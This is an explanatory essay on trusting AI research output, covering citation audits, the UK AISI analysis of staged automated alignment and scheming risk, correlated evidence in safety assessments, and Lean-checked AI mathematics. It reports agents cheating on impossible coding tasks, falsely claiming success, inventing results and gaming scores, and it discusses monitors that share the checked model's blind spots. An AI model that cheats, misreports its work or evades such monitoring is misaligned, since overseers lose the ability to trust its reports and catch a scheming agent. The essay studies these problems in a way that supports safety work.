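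### Invented sources and real sources that don't fit

Audits of research tools have found three kinds of failure, and a tool that avoids one may still have the others. The easiest to detect is a link to a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems. They counted a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of links were invented, depending on the system, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

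Deep research tools invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that did a simple web search. But only two deep research tools were tested, Google's with a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's with 3.5%. Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links, so the comparison reflects Google's tool more than deep research in general.

Software can largely fix this problem. When Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0% to under 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of the links. In a sample of 600 of these, 11% were broken, so for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the most unclassified links, its true share may be nearer 3%. That is still a large improvement.

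A working link can lead to the wrong paper, though. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had AI agents search medical databases to answer questions that researchers haven't settled. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations led nowhere, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that didn't support the claim. One agent named the right covid vaccine trial and gave roughly the right effectiveness, about 91%, but its citation led to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. A reader who saw that the link led to a real medical paper might well have stopped checking.

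The 15.9% figure comes from a model that judged the citations. A model from a different family put it at 10.6%, and no medical experts had checked either figure. With either one, there were at least 15 unsuitable papers for every citation that led nowhere. Jeong also cites an audit of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of the references were invented, so a low rate in medicine doesn't carry over to other fields. *DeepTRACE* found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the tools it tested, so an average is a poor guide to any one tool.

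Omissions are the hardest to measure, because an auditor has to know what should have been there. Jeong had a strong model write a checklist for each question before any answers were marked. For example, an answer about whether drugs that act on the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease must mention a particular mechanism, acknowledge that no such drug has entered a trial for Alzheimer's, and avoid claiming that one works. Using checklists raised the correlation between different model judges' marks from 0.35 to 0.82.

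But an answer passes if it earns half the available marks. If the checklist had only those three items, weighted equally, an answer could leave out the lack of trials and still pass with two thirds of the marks. A checklist also can't reveal an omission if the model that wrote the checklist overlooked the same point.

### What spot-checking can establish

A reader who opens a random sample of a tool's citations builds the track record that Goldman recommended. If 15.9% of the citations don't support their claims, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one of them, while a reader who checks five has a 42% chance of finding none. For the 0.7% of citations that lead nowhere, a reader who checks 20 has about an 87% chance of finding none.

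After twenty checks without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To be reasonably confident that it is below 1%, the reader would need about 300 error-free checks. A small random sample will probably miss any particular claim, as with the false step in the tunnel argument, so if a decision depends on one claim, it makes sense to check that claim first and sample the others.

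Better records make each claim easier to check. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves its intermediate steps so that other AI agents can audit its claims. Its developers took 50 claims from each of three systems, including their own, inflated half of them, and had the agents look for the inflated ones. The agents were most accurate with the records from the developers' own system. This supports keeping good records, although the developers ran the test themselves. Because half the claims were inflated, the test also doesn't show what share of alarms would be false when inflated claims are rare. If an auditor is right 90% of the time and only 5% of claims are inflated, about two thirds of its alarms will be false.

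A check also finds only the errors that the checker looks for. A tool that repairs broken links may replace them with real pages that don't support the claims, and the results will still pass every test of whether the links work. The two judges who disagreed about 15.9% and 10.6% checked the same citations, so any measured error rate depends partly on who does the checking.

As with the novels, checking what a summary says can't reveal what it leaves out, so a reader also has to start from the source, for instance by picking a few results and limitations from the paper and seeing whether the summary includes them. Someone who did this with the diabetes trial could notice in a few minutes that the result for body mass index was missing. With a report on a whole field, the missing item may be a paper that the tool never found, and then the reader has to search the literature again.

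## Combining many studies into one safety assessment

A reader can check a summary of one paper against the paper itself. Deciding what a hundred papers imply together is harder. AI developers may have to do this for every new system, because they hope to have AI agents do much of the research on whether the next system is safe.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at UK AISI examine how that plan could go wrong. In their description, Agent 0 helps people work out how to align Agent 1, or get it to do what people want, and how to tell whether they have succeeded. If the evidence is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps with the research on Agent 2, and so on. Each stage ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. The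 estimate should be calibrated, so that if developers estimate a 2% risk for each of 100 agents, about two of them turn out to be scheming.

The plan resembles proposals that Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Its appeal is that nobody has to align a very powerful system in one step. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the earlier one may be able to do the research that the later one requires. Iterated amplification relies on similar reasoning when it uses the previous round's process to check each new model, and it shares the weakness that one bad round can spoil all the later ones.

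Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the agents don't sabotage the research. They think the plan could still fail, because everyone involved could be sincerely wrong.

### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Much alignment research depends on judgements that are harder to check than whether code runs. Developers can't release a possibly dangerous agent where it could do serious harm, so they have to study something else, such as its honesty in test conversations, and judge how much this reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. Whole fields sometimes get such judgements wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. That mistake harmed nobody, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a scheming agent before anyone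 finds the error.

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot, mainly because training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of. Suppose a set of reports contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 82 errors and miss 18. Training then removes most of the obvious errors, leaving 10 of each kind. Reviewers now find 10 errors instead of 82, so the work looks about eight times better, but the number they miss has only fallen from 18 to 10.

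Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent could name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a system that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human work might not think to look for that. Later agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow, and they may produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

These are predictions, and the paper contains no experiments of its own. It does cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so the figures show that models overstate their work, but not that reviewers miss the overstatements.

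### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do. The figures below are invented because Bowkis and colleagues give none.

Suppose developers start with even odds that the agent is scheming, then run ten studies. Each study comes out reassuring, and a reassuring result is three times as likely from a safe agent as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, each multiplies the odds in favour of safety by three. Together they raise the odds to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that the agent is scheming.

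Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that all ten studies would then have looked reassuring whatever the truth. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that a safe agent always produces reassuring results. The chance that a scheming agent produces ten of them is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.10002.

The risk is therefore 0.10002/(1 + 0.10002), or about 9%, which is more than 5,000 times as high as before. Adding more studies that depend on the theory would hardly lower it. The risk would be about 12% with three such studies and still about 9% with a thousand. But if five of the ten studies didn't depend on the theory, the risk would fall to about 0.04%, so finding evidence independent of the theory is worth a great deal of effort.

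The estimate also depends on how often a safe agent looks safe. Suppose that, when the theory holds, a safe agent produces a reassuring result 75% of the time and a scheming agent does so 25% of the time. The ratio is still three to one, but even a safe agent would now produce ten reassuring results in a row only about 6% of the time. A perfect record therefore suggests that something is wrong with the tests, and it raises the chance that the theory is false from 10% to about 80%. The risk that the agent is scheming is then about 40%, whereas assuming independence would still give 0.002%.

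Studies by AI agents are likely to share more of these hidden assumptions than studies by people, because copies of one model have the same training and settings. Different models also tend to make similar errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that, on its safety questions, the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for people and a model. Human judgement therefore adds more than a second model does, but only if someone can tell when to trust it. Choosing perfectly between people's answers and those of Anthropic's Sonnet would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Across 260 setups, though, the best rules the researchers tried for choosing did slightly worse on average than whichever source was better by itself.

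### Why correct answers to the parts are not enough

Most methods that divide a question have a simple rule for combining the answers. In the permutation puzzles, H's rule specified exactly what to do with X's replies, and in the original version of debate, a claim follows if all its subclaims are true. A safety assessment has no such rule, because the answer to each part is a probability, and the right way to combine them depends on how the parts are related.

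Suppose Hugh gives each of the ten studies to a different copy, and every copy correctly replies that the study favours safety by three to one. Given those ten replies, the risk could be 0.002%, 9% or 40%, depending on what the studies have in common. A copy who has read only one study can't tell Hugh what they have in common.

He can ask another copy to look for shared assumptions. That copy may notice that six studies use the same technique, but it may miss assumptions that researchers all take for granted and often don't write down. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since 1,000 studies make 499,500 pairs. Even comparing every pair can miss a connection. Suppose each of three studies has a 50% chance of being wrong, and either exactly one or all three are wrong. Learning that one is wrong doesn't change the chance that either of the others is wrong, so comparing pairs won't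 reveal that at least one of the three must be wrong.

Christiano had already encountered correlated uncertainty in his work on learning the prior. Prover-estimator debate partly handles it by requiring Bob to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which lets him say that they would fail together. But ten studies have 1,024 combinations, and Bob's probabilities will still be wrong if he doesn't know about the shared theory.

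Some parts also remain hard to judge. For example, experts could easily disagree about a subquestion that might come up, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model reveals about the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

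### Better ways to weigh the evidence

Safety engineers have proposed Bayesian belief networks for this kind of problem. These are diagrams with a node for each claim and an arrow wherever one claim affects the probability of another. For the ten studies, the network would include a node for the shared theory, with an arrow to each study. If someone enters a 10% chance that the theory is false, software will calculate the 9% risk. If nobody thinks to include the theory, the same software will calculate 0.002%. The software does the arithmetic, but people have to identify the assumption. Drawing the network is still worthwhile, because a critic can point out a missing arrow more easily than a gap in a general statement that the evidence looks good.

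Someone also has to estimate the 10%. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, read a summary of one another's figures and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. Suppose four experts put the chance that the theory is false at 5%, and a fifth puts it at 40% because she knows of a case where it failed. In a meeting she might give way to the majority, but with the Delphi method the others read her reason. If it convinces them, the estimated risk rises from about 5% to about 29%. But if all five learned the same theory and have never seen it fail, they will agree on 5%, and their agreement will seem to confirm the estimate. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method as one way to improve human judgement, but they expect such measures to be insufficient.

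They also suggest that agents could replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. To score these studies, a separate agent would read only them and try to predict the original research's conclusions. People could then check five studies thoroughly instead of skimming 500, with fewer relationships between studies to work out. Unlike a summary, the new studies would also provide new evidence.

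The weakness of this idea is its scoring. If the original studies all rest on a false theory, new studies based on the same theory will predict the original conclusions very well. The score can also hide the result that matters most. If 499 studies found nothing wrong and one caught the agent deceiving its testers, new studies that led the reader to expect "nothing wrong" every time would be right in 99.8% of cases. Developers could give the unusual result more weight, but they would first have to recognise its importance.

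They also suggest a test that would at least measure the problem. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use agents to help look for them. Developers could then see which kinds of error the second team misses.

### Research that a benchmark can judge

The case for delegating research is strongest where a test can show whether the research worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults out of smaller models. The faults included deception, making up facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, scored the model on several published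 tests, and tried again.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

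Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scores, each partly due to chance. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by two points, the top score would still be about five points above the average.

One of their trials closely resembles the plan for a series of agents. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations that test for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

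This is good evidence that agents can already reduce faults that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues cite the UK AISI paper and say that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Agents' work can also be very similar. In Chen and colleagues' records, 98% of the methods proposed to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes trained the model on better answers it had produced itself. If that approach fails in some situation the tests don't cover, nearly all of those methods are likely to fail there.

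Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also checked their work. It read their code before each run and later reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result, but a monitor built on the same model as the agents may overlook the same things they do.

### Two papers rejected by people who knew the answer

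In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that no test could score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

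They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, but their judgement was much worse. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Even if all the experiments were sound, the conclusion didn't follow.

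Errors in individual results did less damage. Helpers invented or misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the mistake each time. But the agents made poor use of advice about the whole project and were bad at combining conflicting judgements. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool, which recommended accepting early drafts.

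A second run on the data question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, although it did find a realistic dataset. Two papers is still a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and some of the team's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and plan to repeat the experiment with stronger models.

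These failures were also visible to reviewers, which makes them less dangerous than the ones the UK AISI paper predicts. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and developers won't usually have such people for a new safety question. If later agents write papers that reviewers accept, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement is in judgement and how much in presentation.

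### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid relying on reviewers for at least part of the work by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all had Lean proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. Only about 42% of their main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

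OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Anyone who had counted these as three separate successes would have been wrong about all three because of one mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

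People had found problems in those 17 manuscripts, which are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate may be higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but says that some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the results without Lean proofs, and experts may not be able to settle those quickly by reading them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem unintelligible. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These would help readers judge the model's record, since it attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

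Even when a proof passes Lean, people still have to check that it proves what the paper claims. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, but anyone reading the paper would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

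Another result is disputed over what the mathematics means. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month, then released it after criticism. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post about the release, says the published assessments mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. It also objects that OpenAI described an additional part of the work as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, although the construction has no Higgs field. This is one critic's view, but Lean can't settle the objection, because OpenAI could have described a valid proof incorrectly.

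Nobody knows how to write the conclusion of a safety assessment, such as "this agent isn't scheming", in a form that a computer could check. Researchers might prove something narrower, such as that a monitoring program always records certain actions. Somebody would then have to judge how much that reduces the risk, and whether the proof rests on the same assumptions as the rest of the evidence.
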